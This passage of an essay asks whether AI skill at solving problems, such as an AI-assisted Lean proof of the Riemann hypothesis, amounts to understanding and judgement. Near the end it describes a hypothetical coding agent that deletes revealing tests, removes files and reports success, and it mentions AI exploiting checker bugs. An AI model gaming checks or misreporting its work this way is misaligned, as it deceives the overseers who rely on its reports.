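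To find out, they gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, judge whether an example fitted it, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still got about 28% of the judgements wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and they failed the other two tasks about 40% of the time. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

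In another test, each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to new questions, it was wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time.

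These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the systems of late 2026 misapply concepts they can define. The lasting result is that a model can explain a concept well and still misapply it, which makes a good explanation weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. How much people differ from models is less certain. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than scores from people who did the same tasks. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what they have already spent on it, and still miss it in a friend's story. Conversely, the Hadza bow-makers make excellent bows that they can only partly explain.

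The second test concerns the difference between predicting something and knowing why it happens. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period, in years, equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. A planet four times as far out as the Earth takes eight years, because 8² = 4³. Isaac Newton later explained this pattern with his theory of gravity, which also applies to other stars. Around a star four times as heavy as the sun, the same orbit takes only four years, but someone who knew only Kepler's rule would have predicted eight.

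Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's theory. They trained a small model, of the same general design as a language model, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were new to it. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. Newton's law is

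F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had worked out Newton's theory should have found the task easy, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that would describe those predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one of them, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and distance made no difference at all.

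They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained on game records usually proposed legal moves. When the researchers then trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but in ways that left the same moves legal. It had learned as much about the board as its original task required.

The gravity test was harder than it looks. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model had little chance of inferring that mass from positions, even though the force depends on it. That doesn't explain why the model missed the effect of distance, which can be inferred from positions. But the model was small and trained only on orbits, and Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity. Their experiment shows that excellent predictions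 do not guarantee a grasp of the cause, but not that AI systems in general can't find causes.

### What AI had solved by late 2026

Later tests of new cases were much harder. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they have never put online. Four AI systems, using models available in May 2026, attempted ten of these problems. Expert referees accepted at least one system's solution to seven of them, either as written or with minor revisions. In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations right. The answers in both tests were unpublished, so the models could not simply have recalled them.

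On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis had been open for more than 160 years. It concerns the prime numbers, those divisible only by themselves and 1. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number. There are about 37.6 billion up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's estimate there is off by at most about 1.1 million.

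This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only string together plausible words. Still, a reliable checker can make up for a lot of misunderstanding. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If a checker rejects each wrong step at once and the model tries again, it will need only about 1,700 attempts in total. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that such methods can reach "anything you can definitely test", in a comment that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was alarmed because developers can also test improvements to AI.

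But a checker shows only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. Like the Logic Theorist in the 1950s, any system that finds a long proof has to pick out promising steps from far more than it could try. Judged by its ability to handle new cases, Claude understands a great deal of number theory. Some of the credit belongs to Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, though by his own account Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The evidence is weaker that Claude has the other half of understanding, the ability to explain. Alpöge released the proof without a paper because he thought he couldn't produce anything readable.

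### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this check by hand, but it has so many steps that mathematicians leave it to software.

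A check of this kind guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that it is the conclusion people have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains what readers should test before relying on such code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

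The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records how volunteers applied Buzzard's tests to Alpöge's proof within a day:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
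4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The fourth test matters because Lean once had a bug that put its reliability in doubt, and an AI system rewarded for passing a check might learn to exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Together, these tests make the result more certain than most long proofs that only human referees have read.

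The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code and includes no explanation. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the true one is about 60,000. At ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, reading it would take more than 16 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

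Other computer-checked proofs raise no such difficulty. In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the Lean proof followed a 1995 exposition of the original proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which number theorists had understood for decades. In October the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In both cases people understood the argument before a computer made it more certain, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was known to be correct before people understood it.

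### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", a passage that Tao quotes, rather than by filling a quota of theorems. In the 1970s, Thurston himself had proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but by his own account he did too little to help others follow his thinking. Mathematicians began to leave the field, partly because they thought he was solving its remaining problems.

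Tao extends Thurston's point by asking what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems. They want solutions that are correct, which someone has to verify, and that they can understand, which someone has to explain. Other mathematicians then have to absorb the ideas into their own work, and eventually a result enters the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". These goals used to advance together, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually developed techniques and trained students along the way. AI speeds up finding and checking proofs much more than it speeds up explaining them and absorbing their ideas. In August 2026 Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and three months later they had one.

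Tao expects AI to learn to write better explanations, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces that show the reader where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. They think proof is special because anyone can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. This is not a very strong argument about certainty. They acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and hardly anyone has checked all 15,000 pages of the classification, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run the Riemann proof through several checkers.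 Their argument about value is better, because a mathematician who learns only that the hypothesis is true gains no new ideas to use on the next problem.

Hales instead cares that mathematics is consistent and that science and civilisation can rely on it. The Riemann proof already fully meets that standard, but it has barely begun to meet Thurston's. The two standards serve different users. An engineer needs a formula to be reliable, while a number theorist who wants to extend it needs to know how it works.

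Many mathematicians are now trying to meet Thurston's standard too. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their announcement by looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

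An earlier AI proof gives some reason to think they will succeed. The OpenAI release in October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists worked out how the proof works within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They found no new concepts in it, only unexpected connections between old ones. It relied partly on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had helped pioneer. Alpöge's proof is likely to take much longer to understand, but he suspects most of its length is unnecessary.

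Mathematicians also have some influence over how well future proofs are understood. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises the mathematician Martin Hairer's advice that authors check AI-written arguments adversarially, trace their sources and rewrite them in their own words, which is difficult to do without coming to understand them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are hopeful about putting the whole subject into Lean, but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

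### When success without understanding is enough

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has already brought some benefits. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these are now established, and nobody needs to understand the proof's 60,000 pages to use them.

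Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Surgeons began to use ether in the 1840s, and researchers still don't fully know how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. A randomised trial can establish that a drug works without establishing why, which is roughly what Lean does for a proof. If an AI system found a treatment for Alzheimer's disease in a way that no biologist could follow, and the treatment did well in trials, patients would benefit just as much.

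However, a trial guarantees less than Lean does, because its guarantee covers only people like those who took part, at the doses they took, for as long as the researchers followed them. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Knowing how a treatment works can help doctors anticipate such exceptions.

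Economic policy depends much more on understanding, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For many years people expect inflation of 2%. Whenever it happens to be higher, employers hire more workers, and the records show that 6% inflation goes with 3% unemployment. An AI system that learned from these records would predict unemployment very accurately, and the government might decide to aim for 6% inflation. But once people came to expect 6%, the term in brackets would be zero. Unemployment would return to 5%, and the country would be left with the higher inflation.

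Something similar happened in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. Many economists had treated the trade-off between them as stable. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had asked why it existed, and in the late 1960s they predicted that it would disappear once people came to expect inflation. Like the model that predicted orbits without gravity, the imaginary AI system works well until someone needs an answer about conditions its data did not cover.

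People can benefit from a solution without understanding it themselves. Airline passengers rely on engineers' knowledge of aerodynamics, and a country could likewise rely on an AI system that understood its economy and adjusted the policy as expectations changed. But the government would need a way to tell whether the system understood the economy. Lean can't check an economic policy, and nobody can rerun a decade to compare results. A convincing explanation from the system wouldn't be enough either, because the models of 2025 often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly. Officials would have to test the system on unfamiliar cases, starting with decisions they could reverse.

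## What good judgement requires beyond problem-solving

An AI system that understood an economy perfectly could predict how each policy would affect prices and jobs, but the government would still have to decide how much unemployment to accept for the sake of stable prices. That takes judgement, the ability to decide well when no rule or calculation settles the matter. Choosing which problem to work on and when to stop also takes judgement. Philosophers, planners and computer scientists have long argued that judgement involves more than skill at reaching goals, and if they are right, there could still be too little of it in a world with far more intelligence.

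### Cleverness and a good target

Aristotle drew the distinction in the fourth century BC, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He describes cleverness as the ability to hit "the mark we have set before ourselves", whatever it is. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but otherwise it is "mere smartness". Legg and Hutter's formula measures something very similar, since an agent scores as highly for causing diseases as for curing them. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal. Aristotle thinks wickedness makes people mistaken about which goals are good, so he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

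He doesn't think a good character is enough either. He compares someone with a naturally good disposition but no reason to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly. This part of his account supports the optimist. A charity that wants to prevent malaria but doesn't know how mosquitoes breed already has a good target but lacks knowledge and skill.

His claim about wickedness is harder to accept, because some people know that what they are doing is wrong, and a selfish doctor can give excellent advice. But the distinction between cleverness and having a good goal doesn't depend on that claim. The two are different even if they often go together, and whether greater intelligence tends to improve people's goals is a separate question.

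Aristotle also asks why people shouldn't rely on someone else's practical wisdom, when a patient who wants to get well obeys a doctor and doesn't study medicine. He answers that a good person chooses right actions for their own sake, so someone who only obeyed might do the right things without being good. This is a serious objection to letting an AI system make all one's moral decisions, but a much weaker one to taking its advice on public policy, because a vaccination programme saves the same number of lives whoever proposed it.

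### Why rules need judgement

In 1781 the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that no set of instructions can replace judgement, by which he meant the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. Suppose a town forbids construction that seriously harms its river. Someone has to tell whether a proposed weir would do so. The council could define serious harm as a fall of more than a tenth in the number of fish, but someone would still have to decide which species to count, and whether the weir or a dry summer caused a fall. Each new rule also has to be applied, so at some point a person must simply see that a rule fits the case.

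Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but can't learn it as a body of doctrine. A doctor, a judge or a ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them and still apply them badly. He thought working through examples was the best way to sharpen judgement, though it couldn't make up for a complete lack of talent.

Kant's argument is a good one against expert systems, the AI programs of the 1980s that consisted largely of rules written by specialists. They often failed on cases the specialists hadn't foreseen. The argument is weaker against language models, which acquire most of their skill from examples. A computer's circuits follow exact rules, but the computer doesn't have to interpret them, just as a brain cell doesn't have to interpret the laws of chemistry. The argument shows that a rulebook is not enough for good judgement, but leaves open whether a machine could have it.

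### Calculating and choosing

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts how his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some of his colleagues looked forward to cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum was alarmed, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains his distinction between deciding, a kind of calculation that people can program, and choosing, which takes judgement and can draw on emotions as well as numbers.

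Weizenbaum saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He repeated this view in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), after McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, attacked his book in a review. But he thought this intelligence would be alien to some human affairs, because a computer would learn about the world differently from a person.

Weizenbaum's main objection was moral. McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders but does terrible harm to the patient, and that people who received therapy from a machine would come to regard themselves as mere objects. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes his book's conclusion that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".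 Weizenbaum wrote that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

Because of the word "now", this conclusion holds only as long as nobody knows how to make a computer wise. Researchers could test his prediction about patients. His worry about responsibility would remain even if computers became wise. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that when no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. This is a real danger wherever officials can blame a program for their decisions. It isn't inevitable, because a council can take responsibility for a decision it made with a program's help, as it does when it follows an engineer's advice.

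Weizenbaum also borrowed an example from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the intelligent officials behind American policy in Vietnam "did not judge; they calculated". Since the officials were human, the example counts against calculating without judging, whether people or machines do it. It is also a reason for caution about step 3 of the optimistic argument. The officials were already very able and had a great deal of data, and more of the same ability might only have made them more confident.

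In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith called what computers do well "reckoning" and reserved "judgement" for careful thought that comes with ethical commitment and responsibility for one's actions. On his view, someone with judgement distinguishes their description of the world from the world itself, and cares when the two don't match. Suppose a program estimates flood damage from a map that shows a field where there is now a housing estate. Its answer may be accurate for the map. An engineer with judgement would go and check the site, knowing that people's lives depend on the answer.

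Smith thought that no machine yet had judgement, though he did not claim that none ever could. He feared that people would give reckoning systems work that needs judgement, or start to accept reckoning as good enough in their own thinking. An optimist could reply that an AI agent can compare the map with recent satellite photographs, and that better agents will make such checks more often. That reply is enough only if caring matters solely because it leads people to check. Caring may also be part of being responsible for the result, and an agent that checks well still has nothing to lose if the houses flood.

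### When people dispute the problem itself

All these accounts assume that someone can say what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that planners often can't. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, with "wicked" ones, which have no definitive statement. Street crime, for example, might result from too few police, too many guns, poor laws or a lack of opportunity. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so a planner who settles on a statement of the problem has already chosen much of the solution.

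Rittel and Webber listed other features of wicked problems. No test shows that the work is finished, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. People judge solutions as better or worse, not true or false, and their judgements differ with their values. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a motorway built as a trial can't easily be undone.

Simon's architect also starts without a definite test of a good design, but the client can eventually say which house they would accept. A wicked problem has many clients, who judge solutions by conflicting tests. A more powerful search doesn't help them until they at least roughly agree on what to search for.

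The technology critic Evgeny Morozov accuses technologists of ignoring this. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he used the word "solutionism" for the habit of recasting political and social disagreements as technical problems with computable answers. One of his examples is BinCam, a dustbin with a smartphone in its lid that photographed what people threw away and shared the pictures on Facebook, so that their friends could see how well they recycled. BinCam was meant to reduce waste by changing household habits, whereas a law on packaging would make manufacturers responsible for it. Photographs of rubbish can't settle which approach is fairer.

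Morozov's charge applies to some of what Andreessen says. When Andreessen describes regulation as a barrier to progress, he treats it as an obstacle between everyone and a goal they share. Some regulations are pointless obstacles, but others exist because people who stood to lose from a project objected to it. But the charge does not show that technical solutions fail. Most people agree that a child shouldn't die of measles, and a vaccine is an excellent answer to that problem. Many public decisions involve both technical problems and political disagreements.

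### A town and its dam

Suppose a river sometimes floods a town of 30,000 people, and the council is considering a $70 million dam. The reservoir would cover a valley where 40 families live and their ancestors are buried. Engineers estimate that the chance of a serious flood is 2% a year and that one would cause $50 million of damage, so the dam would prevent an average of 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million of damage a year. It would also supply water and electricity worth $2 million a year after running costs. Together, these benefits would be worth $3 million a year for as long as someone maintains the dam.

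To compare this with the cost, the council needs a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year people have to wait for it. A permanent yearly benefit is worth the yearly amount divided by this rate. At 3%, the dam is worth $3 million/0.03 = $100 million, which is $30 million more than it costs. At 6%, it is worth $50 million, which is $20 million less than it costs. The council can look up its borrowing rate, but not how much weight to give the safety of people in the next century compared with a school it could build today, and the answer could determine whether the dam seems worthwhile.

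The council faces three kinds of question:

| What the council needs | Questions |
|---|---|
| Calculation | How high would a flood rise? What would the dam cost? How much electricity would it produce? How many fish could still get upstream? |
| Weighing | How much should future residents count? Is greater safety for the town worth the loss of 40 homes? Can money make up for a burial ground? |
| Authority to decide | Should the council decide, or the townspeople by a vote? Should the valley families have a veto? What about farmers downstream, who live outside the town? |

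In a vote, the townspeople would easily outnumber the valley families. If the families had a veto, perhaps 150 people could leave 30,000 at risk of flooding. Voting on which method to use would not avoid the difficulty, because someone would first have to decide who could vote, and better knowledge of the river would not help with that.

Intelligence may still help a great deal by finding another option. Suppose an AI system worked out that the town could get most of the benefits for $30 million by repairing its leaking water pipes and letting the river spread over farmland upstream. Nobody would then have to weigh the burial ground against the safety of the town. The landowners might object, but the council could probably compensate them for an occasional lost crop. Problem-solving ability can reduce how much judgement people need, though such an option may not exist.

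### Judgement as a kind of problem-solving

An optimist can go further and reply that weighing values, consulting people and choosing a fair procedure are all problems too, and that some people are better at solving them than others. Judgement would then be a special kind of problem-solving, and AI could supply more of it. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, offer a theory of wisdom that supports this reply. Wisdom is good judgement about important and uncertain matters, and they define it as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, those that people can't solve by analytic methods such as optimisation. They give seven reasons why a problem may be intractable, and the dam illustrates them all:

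| Source of intractability | Meaning | Example from the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values in conflict share no common scale | A safer town against an ancestral valley |
| Transformative outcome | The result changes what people want | Residents who opposed the lake may come to love it |
| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list all the possible outcomes | An industry that doesn't exist yet may need the water |
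| Chaos | The outcome depends heavily on small differences at the start | The exact date of the next storm |
| Nonstationarity | The underlying process changes over time | A warmer climate alters how often the river floods |
| Unfamiliarity | The situation is far outside past experience | The town has never had to move a community |
| Computational explosion | Finding the best answer would take impossible resources | With 100 small flood defences to build or leave out, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations |

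More intelligence would help with some of these much more than others. A better algorithm might find an excellent combination of flood defences without trying every one, and a better climate model would help predict how the river will change. Even an enormous improvement in forecasting would do little about chaos. When values are incommensurable, intelligence can clarify the choice, for instance by showing exactly what each side would lose, but there may be no correct way to weigh one value against another.

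Johnson and colleagues think people handle intractable problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb such as avoiding the worst case, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal methods such as the council's sums. These strategies often conflict, as do the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost."

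Metacognitive strategies are ways of managing one's own thinking. They help people find the information that object-level strategies need, choose between conflicting answers and reject absurd ones. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. Intellectual humility lets her notice what she doesn't know about a patient's history, so she consults a junior colleague who knows more about it. She still has to consider whether his knowledge applies to this patient before she defers to him.

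Intellectual humility would also help the council. The engineers might admit that the chance of a serious flood could be anywhere from 1% to 3% a year, which would put the yearly benefit of the dam between $2.5 million and $3.5 million. At a discount rate of 3%, the dam would be worth between $83 million and $117 million, which is more than it costs even at the low end. At 6%, it would be worth between $42 million and $58 million, which is less than it costs even at the high end. Another study of the river would therefore not settle whether to build the dam, and the council's time would be better spent discussing how much future residents should count.

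Considering other people's perspectives could change the options. If councillors asked the valley families what they feared most, they might learn that the families would agree to move if they could stay together and rebury their dead. They might equally learn that the families would accept no offer. Either way, the council would know something it could not have worked out from property prices.

These are real skills, and nothing in the theory prevents a machine from having them, so the reply saves part of the optimistic argument. But it widens the meaning of "problem". Step 1 concerns reaching a wanted state, but the townspeople and the valley families want different ones. If solving a problem now includes deciding what to want and whose wishes count, step 1 can still be true, but step 4 becomes much harder to establish. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can reach a very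 difficult goal that people had stated exactly, but it is very little evidence that AI can weigh a burial ground against a flood. Researchers have to measure separately whether people or machines that solve problems well also judge well.

The theory also includes good aims, as Aristotle's did. Johnson and colleagues note that concern for others and the common good is central to most models of wisdom. They suggest that even a selfish person may often do best by serving the common good, because people meet the same partners again and care about their reputations. This is plausible for neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years, but it gives the town little reason to be fair to families who will move away, since it need never deal with them again.

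Authority is the part of the dam decision that is hardest to treat as problem-solving. People have no right to take over a neighbour's savings just because they could manage the money better. The town and the valley could agree to let an AI system arbitrate, just as two companies in a dispute can appoint a retired judge. Its skill would be a good reason to choose it, but its authority would come from their agreement.

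### Whether to build wise AI

Johnson and colleagues think developers should try to give AI systems wise strategies. They argue that language models often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and misjudge the strength of their evidence. A system with better metacognition would detect that a situation was unfamiliar, lower its confidence and ask for help. They also see wise strategies as an addition to alignment, or even a replacement for it. People disagree about values, and a system that held firmly to today's values might obstruct moral progress. A system that could handle conflicts between values might be safer.

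One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, so that a system would not do something if any of several conflicting human norms implied that it could be harmful. This makes sense for an agent about to delete someone's files, but it helps the town much less, because leaving the river alone is also a choice. With a 2% risk each year, the chance of at least one serious flood in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, argues more generally that wisdom isn't harmlessness, since a surgeon has to cut a patient to save them. Johnson and colleagues accept that a system would need metacognition to regulate its caution, but knowing when to override a cautious rule itself takes judgement.

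Training such a system would also be difficult. Developers usually reward a model for its output, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues propose rewarding a model only when it combines a suitable strategy with a good answer. But a model might then learn to write humble-sounding sentences without becoming better at recognising its limits. The researchers concede that no test can fully replace real-world experience, and recommend introducing these systems slowly.

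*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an essay for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, opposes the plan. It describes wisdom as a kind of intuition, like the part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that recognises promising moves at a glance, while another part searches through the positions that could follow. An intuition is easy to state but hard to justify, so people would have to take a wise machine's advice on faith. The essay therefore prefers a "Peter Singer AI", named after a philosopher who works out the consequences of common moral beliefs step by step, to a "Dalai Lama AI" whose insights nobody can check. People would supply the moral intuitions themselves, at least until they had good reason to trust the machines.

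The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan had similarly argued in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a program is less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and people can question its assumptions. Aristotle, by contrast, advised people to listen to the unproved sayings of the old and experienced, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. His advice is reasonable in a community that has watched its elders make decisions for decades, but nobody has a comparable record for a newly trained AI system.

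This dispute is partly about words, because Johnson and colleagues count explaining oneself as a benefit of wisdom and do not equate wisdom with intuition. But they also cite evidence that models give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. This hardly matters for the calculations, because the council could check a system's sums however it arrived at them, as volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It matters more for the weighing, because a report could contain only true sentences and still recommend the dam without mentioning the burial ground. Johnson and colleagues suggest making independently trained systems cross-examine each other's conclusions. The valley families could also appoint their own adviser, who would have a strong reason to look for what the report left out.

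Chang agrees that AI needs wisdom but denies that it will emerge as systems become more capable. For Chang, intelligence is used to pursue a goal and wisdom to judge whether anyone should pursue it, so wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". In Chang's hypothetical example, a coding agent told to clean up a collection of software deletes the tests that would have revealed faults, removes inconvenient files and reports success. To prevent this, Chang would add a layer that makes a system determine, before it acts, how far ahead to consider consequences, whose interests to count and which losses would be irreversible.

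Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would take all this into account anyway. Chang replies that getting better at reaching a fixed goal gives a system no reason to question that goal, and that faults such as flattering users have persisted through several generations of models. The first point is convincing for a system with a fixed and mistaken goal. It is less convincing for the coding agent, because the person who gave the instruction obviously didn't want to lose the tests, and a more capable agent might understand the request better. The persistence of flattery isn't strong evidence either, since a fault can persist while becoming much rarer.

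The proposal is also far from complete. Chang writes its first step as

U′ = T(U; H, R, I),

where U is the original objective, H is the time horizon, R is the range of people affected, I is irreversibility and U′ is the revised objective. T is the rule that turns U into U′, and Chang leaves its details to later work, along with any experimental test. For the town, H might be 100 years, R would include the valley families and the farmers downstream, and I would include the loss of the burial ground. Recording all this would stop the council from overlooking it. But T would also have to determine how much each consideration counts, which is what the town can't agree on. Someone would have to apply it to new cases too, so Kant's difficulty would return.

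Chang doesn't expect a machine to settle such questions alone. The layer would pass hard cases to people, who could revise its rules through a legitimate process. Chang admits that it can be hard to tell which authorities are legitimate, and gives the example of an employee who discovers that their institution is defrauding the public. Suppose the councillors secretly owned land that the dam would make valuable. An AI system that obeyed them would help them flood the valley for their own profit. A system that refused because it had decided for itself that the council was illegitimate might be right, but it would be making a political judgement that nobody had authorised.

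## Whether better problem-solvers judge better

Whether weighing values and choosing problems count as problem-solving is partly a question about words. But researchers can measure whether people who solve problems well also judge well, and Andreessen thinks they have settled the matter. In a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, he wrote, "Smarter people have better outcomes in almost every domain of activity". His list includes job performance, income and longevity, but also conflict resolution, parenting, understanding other people's perspectives and life satisfaction. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) notes that AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in, but his claim is about published research, so anyone can check it.

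### Test scores and life outcomes

Psychologists usually express these links as correlations. A correlation of 0 means test scores don't help predict an outcome, and a correlation of 1 means they predict it perfectly. Suppose the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3. Someone with an IQ of 115, who scores higher than 84% of people, would on average do better work than about 62% of people. About 60% of people with above-average scores would do above-average work, as would about 40% of those with below-average scores. The scores would be useful to an employer filling hundreds of vacancies, but they would be a poor guide to how well any one person would do the job.

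For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced it to 0.31. They objected to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high scores, its workers differ less in ability than its applicants, so the correlation is lower among the workers. Researchers had therefore adjusted their figures upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that these adjustments were often too large, because many studies tested existing employees whom the employer had not chosen by their scores. Other psychologists, including Oh, Le and Roth, dispute this reasoning.

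*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, to avoid relying on old data. Its estimate is lower still, at 0.22, or 0.16 before any correction.

| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Above-average scorers who do above-average work |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 67% |
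| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 0.22 | 57% |
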